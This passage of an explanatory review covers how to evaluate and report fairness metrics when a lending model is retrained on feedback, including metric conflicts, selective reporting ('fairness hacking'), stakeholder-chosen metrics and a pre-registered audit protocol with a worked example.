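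Honest participants would still disagree even if every saboteur were removed. Taka and colleagues say that pooling feedback "blends" people's views of fairness. If half the participants want age to count more and half want it to count less, the blended model may satisfy neither half, and its change in DPR depends on which applications each half happened to look at.

### How related projects judged their changes

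The studies by Taka and colleagues grew out of earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues designed an interface for loan decisions after workshops with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan. Participants wanted to know which attributes the model used and how much each one counted. They also wanted to compare similar applications that had different outcomes, which is close to the idea behind Consistency.

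The loan model was a logistic regression with 26 attributes. It had one weight for each attribute, so a user who dragged a bar was asking for a specific change to one weight. XGBoost has no single weight for an attribute, because the attribute can appear in many trees and have different effects in each. As in Taka and colleagues' first study, Nakao and colleagues tried out the feedback only after the sessions. They judged its effect with one metric, disparate impact, which like DPR is a ratio of acceptance rates, and they computed it for one feature that the law does not protect. Conflicts between metrics can't be found with only one metric, so the larger set used in the later studies was a clear advance.

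In *FairCaipi*, Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023) corrected the model's reasons as well as its decisions. Their program picks the loan application the model is least certain about and shows the user the decision and the attributes that led to it. If the decision is wrong, the user corrects it. If it is right but being a woman counted against the applicant, or being a man counted in favour, the program adds a copy of the application with the gender switched and the decision unchanged. The training data then contains two applications that differ only in gender and have the same outcome, which makes gender less useful for predicting the decision.

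They tested the method on 1,000 German credit records, with a simulated user who always knew the right answer. After 100 rounds, all five group metrics had improved for gender, the only protected attribute they examined. The gap in rates of unfavourable decisions fell from 0.089 to 0.045, and accuracy rose from 73% to 76%, or nine more correct decisions among 300 test records. The study used no individual fairness metric and, like those of Taka and colleagues, had no control retraining. Every round added a correctly labelled application to the training data, whether or not gender had played a part, and about 30 rounds also added a copy with the gender switched. A control without these copies would show how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

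Heidrich and colleagues also list the best value that each metric reached during the 100 rounds, but these values cannot all come from one model. They define their equalized odds score as the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The best values for these two gaps are −0.0007 and 0.0038, which average about 0.0016, but the best value listed for equalized odds is −0.0038. The values after the last round are consistent with each other but considerably less impressive, with the equalized odds score going from −0.157 to −0.091.

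The same study compared its method with Reweighing, which gives training records different weights so that both groups have the same acceptance rate. Reweighing completely closed the gap in acceptance rates, but the gap in true-positive rates grew from 0.051 to 0.124. Someone who judged both methods only by acceptance rates would have preferred Reweighing.

*FairLoop* (Möhrlein, Käppel and colleagues, 2025) relies on a user's judgement instead of fairness metrics. The software works on neural networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as a hospital's cancer screening. It approximates the network with a decision tree that people can read, and the user removes any branch that seems unfair. The software then relabels the training data with the edited tree and trains the network further on the new labels. In a simulated example, the user deletes a rule that denies women screening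 but keeps a rule that uses gender to choose between a prostate and a breast examination. An audit that treated every effect of gender as unfair would flag both rules.

To check whether the edit worked, the user derives a new tree from the retrained network and looks for the unfair branch. This can confirm that a particular rule is gone, which none of Taka and colleagues' metrics can do. But the tree only approximates the network, and a user who looks for one rule may overlook a new disadvantage for another group. Möhrlein and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of fairness metrics is a limitation, and they had not yet tested the software with users. They report accuracy but warn that it may appear to fall because they measure it against the original labels.

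Lay people's objections can also be used to evaluate a model without retraining it. In *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation Via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback From Non-expert Stakeholders*, Telukunta and Nadendla (2025) studied which group metrics an auditor can calculate from the rate at which people disagree with a model. Some, such as calibration, can be calculated exactly. For others, including equal opportunity, the disagreement rate only limits the range of possible values, because people have not supplied the labels the metric needs. A lender using objections this way would learn where its applicants disagree with its model before deciding whether to retrain it.

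## Choosing and reporting among metrics that disagree

A lender that has retrained its model and computed every metric still has to tell its managers, its regulator or the public what happened. For the running example, it could truthfully write either of these sentences:

- After retraining, the two groups' acceptance rates are closer together (DPR rose from 0.71 to 0.84), and so are their repayers' chances of getting a loan (EOD fell from 0.10 to 0.04).
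- After retraining, the model makes more mistakes (accuracy fell from 76% to 74%), and the gap between the groups' repayment rates nearly doubled (PPD rose from 0.06 to 0.12).

Readers would probably approve the update if they saw only the first sentence and reject it if they saw only the second. Every number is correct, so they couldn't detect the selection by checking the arithmetic. They would have to know which other metrics the lender had computed.

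### Fairness hacking

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares this kind of selection to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks significant. The paper describes two forms. In *inter-metric* hacking, the analyst keeps the protected attribute and searches for a metric that gives the desired result. In *intra-metric* hacking, the analyst keeps the metric and adds or drops attributes.

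In one test, a logistic regression predicted how much health care people use, based on an American survey of medical spending. Four of twelve metrics indicated bias against white people and the other eight indicated bias against Black people, so an analyst could have supported either claim by choosing a single metric.

The survey also had 134 yes-or-no attributes to test. The true-positive gap by race was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for all 134 tests, the interval widened to −9.3 to 33.4, which includes zero. Correction guards against false alarms, but a company can misuse it by adding attributes nobody asked about until a real gap stops being significant. Meding and Hagendorff point out that researchers who p-hack want a significant result, whereas a company accused of discrimination may want a non-significant one. A lender should therefore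 fix the list of attributes in advance and correct for that list only.

Some fairness metrics miss large differences in accuracy between groups. Meding and Hagendorff simulated a model that was 70 percentage points less accurate for one group than for the other, and neither the gap in acceptance rates nor the average odds difference showed a significant bias. The toolkit they used calculates the average odds difference by averaging signed gaps, which can cancel out.

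### One model, 28 evaluations

An analyst can get very different scores with the same metric. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) shows this with *multiverse analysis*, a method from psychology. The analyst lists the plausible options at each step, runs every combination and reports all the results.

Their models predicted whether Americans on low incomes had public health insurance. Nine design decisions, such as the type of model and the treatment of age, produced 61,440 models. The researchers scored each one by its equalized odds difference for race (the larger of the two error-rate gaps). They varied three aspects of the evaluation:

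- whether to compare every racial group separately or white people with everyone else (two options);
- whether to test on racial groups that they had dropped from the training data (two options);
- whether to test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as US citizens or residents of Los Angeles (seven options).

On a scale from 0 to 1, the score varied by at least 0.9 across the 28 combinations for 94.51% of the models. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when the researchers tested it on everyone and kept all groups separate, but a perfect 0 under another combination.

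These figures probably exaggerate the problem for most lenders, because very small groups can dominate this score. The smallest group made up 0.01% of the training data, and in a subset such as one city, a handful of people could push the score to 1. An honest auditor would also reject some of the options, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving groups out. But merging all minorities into one group is a more ordinary choice, and they found it can consistently hide unequal treatment.

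How Simson and colleagues split the data into training and test sets affected the fairness score more than any other design decision. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the score by itself, and a further 31.3% in combination with the decision threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking of decisions could differ for other data. Developers who change how they split the data during retraining may not realise this can affect fairness.

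A small multiverse analysis takes a lender almost no extra work once it has both models' decisions. Suppose the analysis varies only the labels in the running example. As before, reviewers relabel 20 of group B's recorded defaulters as repayers, and we assume they find no errors in group A.

| Metric | Original labels, frozen | Original labels, updated | Reviewed labels, frozen | Reviewed labels, updated |
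|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPR | 0.711 | 0.837 | 0.711 | 0.837 |
| EOD | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.155 | 0.045 |
| PPD | 0.064 | 0.124 | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| Accuracy | 76.0% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 74.8% |

With the reviewed labels, accuracy rises slightly and PPD hardly changes, so most of the bad news in the second summary disappears. The good news in the first summary holds with either set of labels, but it might not hold in a comparison at the same acceptance rate.

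### Reporting every metric

The most obvious defence against selective reporting is to publish every metric measured. Dai and Xiao argue for keeping metrics that contradict one another, because each represents a view of fairness that some people hold, and dropping one removes that view from the evaluation. They also compare fairness to Wittgenstein's example of games, which share no single feature, and conclude that several partial measures preserve more of the idea than one.

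Their third argument is that training a model on conflicting objectives stops it from exploiting the weaknesses of any single one. Part of the evidence comes from image analysis, where a method for handling conflicts between two tasks improved performance on both. That may be a reason to train models on several objectives, but it doesn't show that readers will understand seventeen fairness scores.

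A full table of metrics also lets a lender's marketing department and its critics each quote the row they like. Meding and Hagendorff therefore doubt that analysts should report every metric, and prefer metrics that can be justified for the decision at hand. They add that analysts who do report all of them should explain why they set some results aside. A lender can combine full reporting with justified selection by naming the metrics it will base its decision on before it sees any results, and publishing the others as well.

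Even a complete list of metrics may lack the most important quantity. For a 2026 scoping review of clinical prediction, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matos and colleagues found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies. Eighteen were specific to health care. Only one of the 62 measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do patients more good than harm. A hospital could report the other 61 without learning whether its model helps one group of patients more than another. The loan battery similarly omits affordability.

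### Choosing with a flowchart

Another approach is to choose a metric by rule. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) provides a flowchart with twelve criteria, including whether base rates are equal, whether the data are biased, and whether precision or recall matters more. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) has a table of metrics with suitable uses, advantages and drawbacks. It suggests equal acceptance rates for hiring and other selections that require demographic parity. It notes that regulators can check this metric easily and without observed outcomes, but that the metric doesn't distinguish correct decisions from incorrect ones.

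A lender that follows such a guide can choose its metrics before retraining, and an outsider can retrace the choice. But someone still has to decide which of the flowchart's criteria matter more, such as recall or precision. A lender that considers recall (the true-positive rate) more important will look at EOD, which improved in the running example, while one that considers precision more important will look at PPD, which got worse. Applicants who would repay have reason to care about recall, and a bank that loses $700 on each default has reason to care about precision.

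A good test of any guide to choosing a fairness metric is to give several analysts the same case and see whether they choose the same metric. If they don't, a lender could decide which metric it wants and then answer the guide's questions in a way that leads to it.

### Dropping metrics that overlap

Some metrics measure nearly the same thing, so a lender might keep one from each family. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, looked for such families among 26 metrics of a model's decisions and four metrics of a dataset. They used seven datasets and three training methods, two of which are designed to reduce bias. They repeated the training 25 times on different samples and grouped the metrics that were strongly correlated. The 26 decision metrics formed seven families, and the four dataset metrics formed three.

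Disparate impact (the ratio behind DPR), the true-positive gap and average odds difference fell into one cluster, the gap in false discovery rates (equal in size to PPD) into another, and the Theil index into a third. This fits the running example, where DPR, EOD and AOD improved together while PPD got worse, and Taka and colleagues' first study, where retraining on the "unfair" labels had the same effect.

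Majumder and colleagues recommend testing one metric per cluster, which would keep a lender from counting the same improvement three times. But one metric in a cluster can pass while another fails. On a set of German credit records, the median true-positive gap between men and women was 0.077, within the researchers' limit of 0.1. The false-positive gap was 0.300, well over the limit. Both metrics belong to the same cluster, so a lender that tested only the first would have missed the larger gap.

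*Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh, 2021) describes a program that sorts metrics into families of correlated metrics using the user's own data. The program draws many training sets with different proportions of each group and outcome, trains a model on each set and computes 16 group metrics. It uses 1,000 models per round and averages the correlations between metrics over 30 rounds. It then picks a metric at random, groups it with every metric whose correlation with it is above a chosen cut-off, and repeats this with the remaining metrics. The user keeps one representative from each family.

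The correlations changed with the dataset and the type of model. They were generally weaker for neural networks, which therefore needed more representatives. A lender can't safely copy a short list from a published study, and it may need a new list if retraining replaces a logistic regression with a neural network.

Anahideh and colleagues also tested what happens when developers reduce unfairness on one representative metric. Metrics in the same family generally improved too, but others could get worse. In one test on German credit data, equalized odds and predictive parity had a correlation of only 0.02. An adjustment for equalized odds worsened predictive parity, which a lender would have missed if it had dropped predictive parity from its audit.

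Their example families use a correlation cut-off of 0.5, which is too low for judging a single update. If two metrics follow a bell curve across models and have a correlation of 0.5, they will move in opposite directions in a third of comparisons between two randomly chosen models. With a correlation of 0.9, they will still do so in about 14% of comparisons. Dropping a metric is safest when algebra makes it redundant, as with the false-negative gap, which always has the same size as the true-positive gap.

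Correlations can also mislead when two metrics have opposite signs. The false-negative gap and the equal opportunity gap are the same size with opposite signs, so closing one closes the other. But Anahideh and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between them and warn that reducing one will make the other worse. Majumder and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring the sign of the correlation when they form clusters.

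### Combining metrics into one score

A single score is easy to track from one update to the next. To build one, the lender first has to make all the metrics improve in the same direction. *I think this is fair* suggests rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1 and replacing x with 1 − x wherever a higher value is fairer, so that 0 is always the ideal. DPR then becomes 1 − DPR, which falls from 0.289 to 0.163 in the running example.

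The weights come next, and they can determine the verdict.

| Average of | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---:|---:|
| EOD and PPD | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 1 − DPR, EOD, AOD and PPD | 0.138 | 0.088 |

The first score is unchanged, although each of its two gaps moved by about 6 percentage points. The second falls by more than a third, largely because three of its four parts overlap. A lender could make the combined score rise instead by giving PPD enough weight. Publishing the weights would let readers object to them, but readers would still need the separate metrics because the average doesn't show how each one changed.

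*I think this is fair* mentions two other ways to combine metrics. A lender can require a model to satisfy all of them, or it can rank them and let the more important ones take precedence. The update in the running example fails if both EOD and PPD must improve, but passes if EOD takes precedence.

### The Fairness Disagreement Index

An analyst could try to measure how much the metrics disagree instead of averaging them. Alsayed (2026) proposes an index for this in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* and tests it on face recognition, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. The dataset has no demographic labels, so Alsayed divided people into four groups by the first letter of their names (A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z).

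For each metric, the analyst rescales the groups' values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For every pair of metrics i and j, the analyst then computes D, the average difference between their rescaled values across the groups, and R, the average difference between the groups' ranks. The Fairness Disagreement Index (FDI) is

FDI = average over all pairs of (½ Dᵢⱼ + ½ Rᵢⱼ).

A value of 0 means perfect agreement. Alsayed reports values from 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and from 0.99 to 1.05 for another, and concludes that the metrics disagree substantially.

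We can check the formula against the paper's table of representative results for the four groups. The last four columns are the rescaled values, including those for the error rate (1 minus accuracy).

| Group | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | Accuracy, rescaled | FPR, rescaled | FNR, rescaled | Error rate, rescaled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
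| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three metrics rank the groups in the same order, from A (best) to D (worst). But high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad, and the formula doesn't reverse either scale. Group A therefore gets a 1 for accuracy and a 0 for each error rate, which the index treats as the greatest possible disagreement. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate (1 − accuracy) fixes this.

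| Pair | D, with accuracy | R, with accuracy | D, with error rate | R, with error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy (or error rate) and FPR | 0.707 | 2 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Accuracy (or error rate) and FNR | 0.690 | 2 | 0.024 | 0 |
| FPR and FNR | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| FDI | 0.908 | | 0.021 | |

Almost all the apparent disagreement disappears once the directions match, so a high value of the published formula is not evidence of conflict between metrics. Alsayed's index values come from different decision thresholds, so this calculation doesn't show what they would be if the directions matched.

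The table's accuracy, FPR and FNR columns also can't all describe the same decisions. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR, so group A's accuracy should lie between 0.95 and 0.97. The table gives 0.90, and the other three groups' accuracies are too low as well.

Even with aligned directions, the FDI would be of little use for judging an update. Its scale depends on the number of groups, because two opposite rankings differ by an average of 2 ranks with four groups and 5 with ten. With two groups, rescaling sets the lower value to 0 and the higher to 1, however small the gap, and the FDI becomes the share of metric pairs that rank the groups in opposite orders. In the running example, group A has the higher acceptance rate, true-positive rate, false-positive rate and repayment rate under both models. If the lender treats a high value of each as an advantage, the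 FDI is 0 before and after retraining. If it treats a high false-positive rate as a disadvantage, the FDI is 0.5 both times. Either way, the FDI doesn't show that retraining improved EOD but worsened PPD.

### Letting stakeholders choose

All these methods require somebody to decide which kinds of unfairness matter, and the people affected by the model's decisions have a good claim to that role. In *I think this is fair*, researchers gave people without AI training the choices that experts usually make. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a credit-rating model. They selected the features for which the model should be fair, paired each feature with one of eight metrics or a metric they defined themselves, and set the largest amount of unfairness they would accept.

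The researchers analysed 128 feature-metric pairs from 26 participants. Participants chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a metric of their own 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity. Only six of the 26 participants chose the same metric for every feature. Most of the custom metrics combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity with counterfactual fairness.

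Participants selected six features on average, more than the two or three that experts usually examine in this dataset. The most common choices were gender and foreign-worker status, with 21 people each, followed by age, with 20. Fifteen people chose whether the applicant had registered a telephone, which they considered irrelevant to creditworthiness.

A lender that reported only DPR by gender and age would be using a metric that none of these people wanted. But the sample was small, young and highly educated, and the researchers excluded four other people who cared about affordability instead of equal outcomes, so the result doesn't show that the public rejects demographic parity. The software's descriptions of each metric's strengths and weaknesses may also have influenced the choices.

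It also showed people each metric's result for the current model while they were choosing. That helps them understand the metrics, but in a before-and-after comparison, someone who already likes or dislikes the update could pick the metric that supports their view. A lender could explain the metrics with invented data and reveal the real results after people have chosen.

The participants' tolerances were stricter than the 10% or 20% that experts often allow. They accepted an average deviation of 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalized odds by foreign-worker status. Small audits can't check such strict limits reliably. If a model accepts about 80% of repayers in each of two groups of 100, the standard error of the gap is 5.7 percentage points, so the audit would often fail fair models and pass unfair ones.

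### Negotiating a shared choice

When people want different metrics, a lender needs a way to reach a joint decision. *EARN Fairness* tested one such procedure, named for the words explain, ask, review and negotiate. In one-hour individual sessions, 18 participants learned about eight metrics through interactive charts and examples, then each named three favourites and gave reasons. The researchers sorted them into three teams of six, deliberately separating people with similar preferences. Each team then had an hour to review the metrics together and agree unanimously on a choice.

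The participants initially disagreed about which metric should come first. Seven chose *conditional statistical parity*, which requires equal acceptance rates among people who share a relevant characteristic, such as the same type of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose Consistency, with both counts including two people who ranked those metrics equally. As in the later study, nobody ranked demographic parity first.

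Team 1 eliminated options by majority vote until it was split three against three. It settled on conditional statistical parity as the main metric, with counterfactual fairness as a second check if someone complained. Team 2 also tried voting, but its members insisted on unanimity and would not give up their favourites. They resolved the deadlock by using conditional statistical parity first, followed by both counterfactual fairness and Consistency. In Team 3, which had one member absent, a few people dominated the debate. The team chose the same two metrics as Team 1 but put counterfactual fairness first.

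All three teams reached agreement without help from the researchers, who had prepared a formal voting method in case they failed. That is encouraging, but three teams are too few to show how often the procedure would succeed or whether other applicants would accept the outcome. The teams agreed by combining metrics, and those metrics can still conflict. Strong personalities can also shape a debate like Team 3's, so a lender would need to check whether quieter members really agree.

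Following the teams' choices, we compare applicants in the same income band in the running example. In the higher band, the frozen model accepts 75% of both groups, and the updated model accepts 75% of group A and 80% of group B. In the lower band, the frozen model accepts 40% of group A and 35% of group B, and the updated model accepts 40% and 44%. The largest gap in either band is 5 percentage points for both models, but it favours group A under the frozen model and group B under the updated one. The size of the largest gap is therefore unchanged, although DPR rose from 0.71 to 0.84.

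The order of the metrics also matters. If the updated model did worse than the frozen one on the flip test, Team 3 would immediately count this against the update, while Team 1 would notice it only if somebody complained.

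## A protocol for evaluating every update

A lender that chooses its metrics and margins after seeing the results can nearly always find a version of the audit that its update passes. The protocol in the table therefore requires the lender to make those choices before seeing the results. Most of its parts come from published research, but nobody has tested the whole sequence at a working lender. Steps 3, 4 and 8 are proposals based more on judgement than evidence.

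| Step | What to record | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The two models, the population, the metric and the expected change | Ceross and Zhu's advice on defining the target of an audit |
| 2. Freeze models, data, groups and code | File hashes, thresholds, group definitions, software and hardware | Experiments in which each of these altered the results |
| 3. Give each metric a role | Which metrics must improve, which must not worsen, and why | Judgement |
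| 4. Fix the margins | Each margin, who agreed to it, and what happens if the audit is inconclusive | Judgement, informed by simulations |
| 5. Run control retraining | Number of runs, seeds and label flips | Experiments on retraining and random seeds |
| 6. Compute the battery | Every metric, with paired counts for each group and outcome | Arithmetic |
| 7. Give intervals | The method, its assumptions and the number of resamples | Statistical theory and simulations |
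| 8. Apply the rule | A verdict on each condition and on the whole update | Judgement |
| 9. Publish every result | The full table and any departure from the plan | Studies of selective reporting |

### Decisions to make before the results

The lender first has to state whether its claim is about the updated model or about the effect of the feedback, because only a claim about the feedback requires control retraining and repeated runs. A lender that only wants to decide whether to deploy the updated model can skip step 5, as long as it doesn't attribute the result to the feedback.

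To show later that the files haven't changed, the lender can record a *hash* of each one, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does. Zhang and Chu check the hashes of their models and input data before every run. They explain that the record should also include the hardware and software versions, because some software stores numbers as "float32" but by default multiplies them at lower precision on newer graphics processors.

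In step 3, the lender gives each metric one of three roles. *Target metrics* must improve, *guard metrics* must not worsen by more than a set margin, and the lender reports the rest for information. A good guard is one likely to worsen when the target improves. When EOD is the target and base rates differ, PPD is an obvious choice. A lender could also limit how far any group's true-positive rate may fall, so that an update can't pass by rejecting more repayers in the group with the higher rate.

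The update passes only if it meets every condition. If it truly fails one, it can pass only when the 95% interval for that condition misses the true value in the update's favour, which happens at most 2.5% of the time if the interval is valid. The lender therefore doesn't need to correct for the number of conditions, as it would if meeting any one of them were enough.

Ceross and Zhu say that a margin should reflect the model's existing performance, the consequences of errors for each group, expert knowledge and the views of the people affected. Margins are easier to judge when expressed as numbers of people. If only group B's true-positive rate changes, a fall of 0.02 in EOD means that four more of the group's 200 repayers get loans. If only group B's repayment rate changes, a rise of 0.05 in PPD means about 11 more defaults among 212 loans.

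The lender should also check whether the audit is large enough to be conclusive. Suppose an update truly cuts EOD by 0.060, as the running example suggests, and the lender requires a fall of at least 0.02. An audit with 400 repayers in group A and 200 in group B would confirm the required fall only about 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 1,050 repayers in group A and 530 in group B. If the lender can't get that many, it should expect an inconclusive result, and it shouldn't loosen the margin to avoid one.

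### Applying the rule to the running example

Suppose the lender decides in advance that EOD must fall by at least 0.02 and PPD may rise by at most 0.05. EOD fell by 0.060, with an interval for the change from −0.105 to −0.015. The result is inconclusive because the upper end of the interval is above −0.02, and the whole interval must lie below that value to meet the EOD condition.

PPD rose by 0.060. If the analyst treats the four repayment rates as coming from separate samples, a rough interval for the change runs from −0.04 to +0.16. Because this interval extends both below and above the lender's margin of 0.05, the lender can neither show nor rule out harm beyond that margin.

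The update therefore does not pass, although the audit hasn't shown that it is harmful. The estimated fall in EOD is three times what the lender required, while the estimated rise in PPD is just over the limit. This rule puts the burden of proof on the new model, which protects applicants from new harms but also keeps the current model, which rejects 30% of group B's repayers and 20% of group A's. A lender that considers the existing gap more urgent could instead deploy an update unless the audit shows harm. This update would then go ahead on the same numbers, so the lender has to choose between the rules before it sees the results.

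The easiest additional data to obtain are the defaulters' records, which the lender already has. The earlier paired table covered only repayers. Suppose that 5 defaulters in group A and 4 in group B are accepted by the frozen model but not the updated one, and that 9 in group A and 26 in group B are accepted by the updated model but not the frozen one. A paired calculation then gives an interval for PPD of +0.016 to +0.104. The rise is now hard to attribute to chance, but it could still be above or below the 0.05 limit.

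The number of extra applicants the lender needs depends on the true rise. If a larger audit also estimated 0.060, the lender would need about 20 times as many applicants to show that the rise exceeds 0.05, because the two numbers are close. If the estimate fell to 0.02, about twice as many would be enough to rule out harm beyond the margin. For EOD, the lender would need only about 30% more repayers, as calculated earlier.

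Reviewing the labels might help more than adding applicants. With the reviewed labels from the earlier example, PPD rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. But the lender can base its verdict on those labels only if it planned to do so from the start. Otherwise, it should publish the result as a reason to run another audit.

The lender also can't keep adding applicants until the interval clears the margin, because each extra check raises the probability of passing by chance. Ceross and Zhu warn that such stopping rules need their own justification, and they cite a method by Chugg and colleagues that controls false alarms when auditors check repeatedly. The simplest solution is to fix the size of a second audit in advance and judge the update on the new applicants alone.

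### The reporting table

This one-page table covers the running example and uses the invented paired counts. The intervals for EOD, PPD and AOD are for signed gaps, meaning group A's rate minus group B's.

| Metric and role | Old | New | Change | 95% interval | Group rates, old → new | Group sizes | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|---|
| EOD, must fall by at least 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.040 | −0.060 | −0.105 to −0.015 | TPR: A 80.0% → 79.0%, B 70.0% → 75.0% | Repayers: A 400, B 200 | Inconclusive |
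| PPD, may rise by at most 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.124 | +0.060 | +0.016 to +0.104 | PPV: A 84.2% → 83.2%, B 77.8% → 70.8% | Accepted: A 380 → 380, B 180 → 212 | Inconclusive |
| DPR, for information | 0.711 | 0.837 | +0.126 | +0.069 to +0.183 | Acceptance: A 63.3% → 63.3%, B 45.0% → 53.0% | A 600, B 400 | None |
| AOD, for information | 0.100 | 0.025 | −0.075 | −0.114 to −0.036 | FPR: A 30.0% → 32.0%, B 20.0% → 31.0% | Defaulters: A 200, B 200 | None |
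| Theil index, for information | 0.185 | 0.184 | −0.001 | −0.015 to +0.013 | Average benefit: A 0.967 → 0.967, B 0.950 → 1.030 | A 600, B 400 | None |
| Accuracy, for information | 76.0% | 74.0% | −2.0 points | −3.7 to −0.3 points | A 76.7% → 75.3%, B 75.0% → 72.0% | A 600, B 400 | None |
| **Whole update** | | | | | | | **Does not pass** |

A real report would add CDD, Consistency and the flip test, all of which require each applicant's record. If the lender makes a claim about feedback, the report would also include the results of the control runs.

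The DPR row shows why the roles matter. DPR rose above the familiar 0.8 threshold, and its interval lies well above zero, so a marketing department would probably want to emphasize it. But readers can see that the lender had decided DPR would not determine the verdict.

Ceross and Zhu recommend that an audit report document the target, the audit data, the uncertainty, the decision and the outcomes for each group. The table gives the group outcomes, the intervals and the verdicts. The lender needs a page of notes for the rest, including how it sampled applicants and obtained labels, the full paired counts, and why it trusts its interval method and chose its margins.

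Ceross and Zhu's checklist is stricter about time than the protocol because it covers a series of updates rather than one. It requires stating the reporting periods and the weight given to each, since an average over ten periods can show a smaller gap even if the gap grew in the latest one. The protocol covers more metrics and adds metric roles and control retraining, whereas Ceross and Zhu deal only with gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates between two groups. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their checklist in a real deployment or with stakeholders.

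### When to repeat the audit

The lender should repeat the audit whenever it retrains the model or changes the threshold or the preprocessing. After a change of hardware or numerical precision, it should at least do a quick check that the decisions are the same. Zhang and Chu propose that auditors list the permitted computing setups before scoring anyone, then report how much each verdict varies across them, separately from the sampling error. For an ordinary loan model, this is probably needed only when a result is close to its limit.

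If each of five updates raises PPD by 0.03, every one of them could satisfy the 0.05 limit, given enough data, but PPD would have risen by 0.15 in total. The lender should therefore keep the first model it audited as well as the latest one, and compare each update with both. Ceross and Zhu compare with the initial model in every period, which reveals such gradual change.

A yearly audit of the deployed model would also detect changes in fairness gaps caused by changes in the applicant pool, but it doesn't replace comparing the model before and after retraining.

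### Updates that preserve a chosen property

A lender that retrains its model every month might want to know in advance which changes would leave an audit's result the same. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies this problem for an auditor who sees only a model's decisions. The model's owner supplies a sample of records with those decisions and describes the set of models it might switch to, such as a family of random forests. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model is in use now.

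The auditor then searches this set for models whose value on a chosen property is within a tolerance ε of the current model's. Ajarra and Basu call these models the *prospect class*. The auditor has to find only one of them in *weak auditing* and all of them in *strong auditing*. Yan and Zhang's earlier approach kept the model's predictions fixed on the audited records, which in practice allowed hardly any real updates.

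Most of their results concern statistical parity, here the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. For weak auditing of a finite set of N candidate models, with a chance δ of failure, they give a sample size on the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8N/δ).

If we take the constants literally, we need about 86,000 records for 1,000 candidates, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure. Ten times as many candidates would add only about 17,000 records, but halving the tolerance would quadruple the total. The formula covers the worst case, so a particular audit might need far fewer.

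They tested the method by replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest, using the COMPAS data and a dataset on student performance. They write that the errors in estimating statistical parity stayed below their tolerance of 0.005. However, their summary table for 1,000 samples lists errors of 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for the student data, so the experiments support the method less strongly than the text suggests.

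The method assumes that the records are independent draws from the relevant population and that the owner has described its possible updates correctly. It also protects only the property the auditor has chosen. If a new model accepts 100 repayers and 80 defaulters in group B instead of 140 and 40, and leaves group A unchanged, group B's acceptance rate is still 45% and statistical parity is the same. But group B's true-positive rate falls from 70% to 50%, and EOD triples to 0.30. Because the definition does not depend on which group is ahead, a model that favoured group B by 18.3 percentage points would also count as preserving the property.

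Ajarra and Basu show how to extend the framework to other properties, such as overall error. Even with this extension, the framework finds models that keep a property's value the same, whereas feedback retraining is meant to change something. A lender would find the framework most useful for routine updates between full audits.

### When a provider changes the model

The protocol assumes that the lender can keep its old model, but companies that use a language model through a provider often can't. In September 2025, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had four such models decide how much to invest in a startup, using pitches that differed only in the founder's name, gender and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, a third was no longer available through the same service, and only one still ran under its original name.

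Even that model gave different results. It offered founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more than other founders in 2025, and 0.37 more in 2026. Its premium for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to about zero. A joint test of nine effects found a change (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after correction in the analysis that allowed for differences between individual names. Facchini also hadn't recorded which version answered in 2025. The evidence that the model changed while keeping the same name is therefore suggestive, while the disappearance of the other three models is well documented.

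A comparison of two DeepSeek models shows how a bias can move from one metric to another. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and in its successor that gap grew to 33 points. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An audit that measured only those amounts would have found a large improvement.

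Providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, the provider gave three months instead of six. Facchini recommends recording which version answers each request and starting a new audit when a provider announces a retirement or redirects a model's name to another model. A lender that depends on such a model should also run it on a held-out set and save the decisions before the provider switches it off, because afterward the lender will have only those decisions to compare with the new model's.

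### What the law requires

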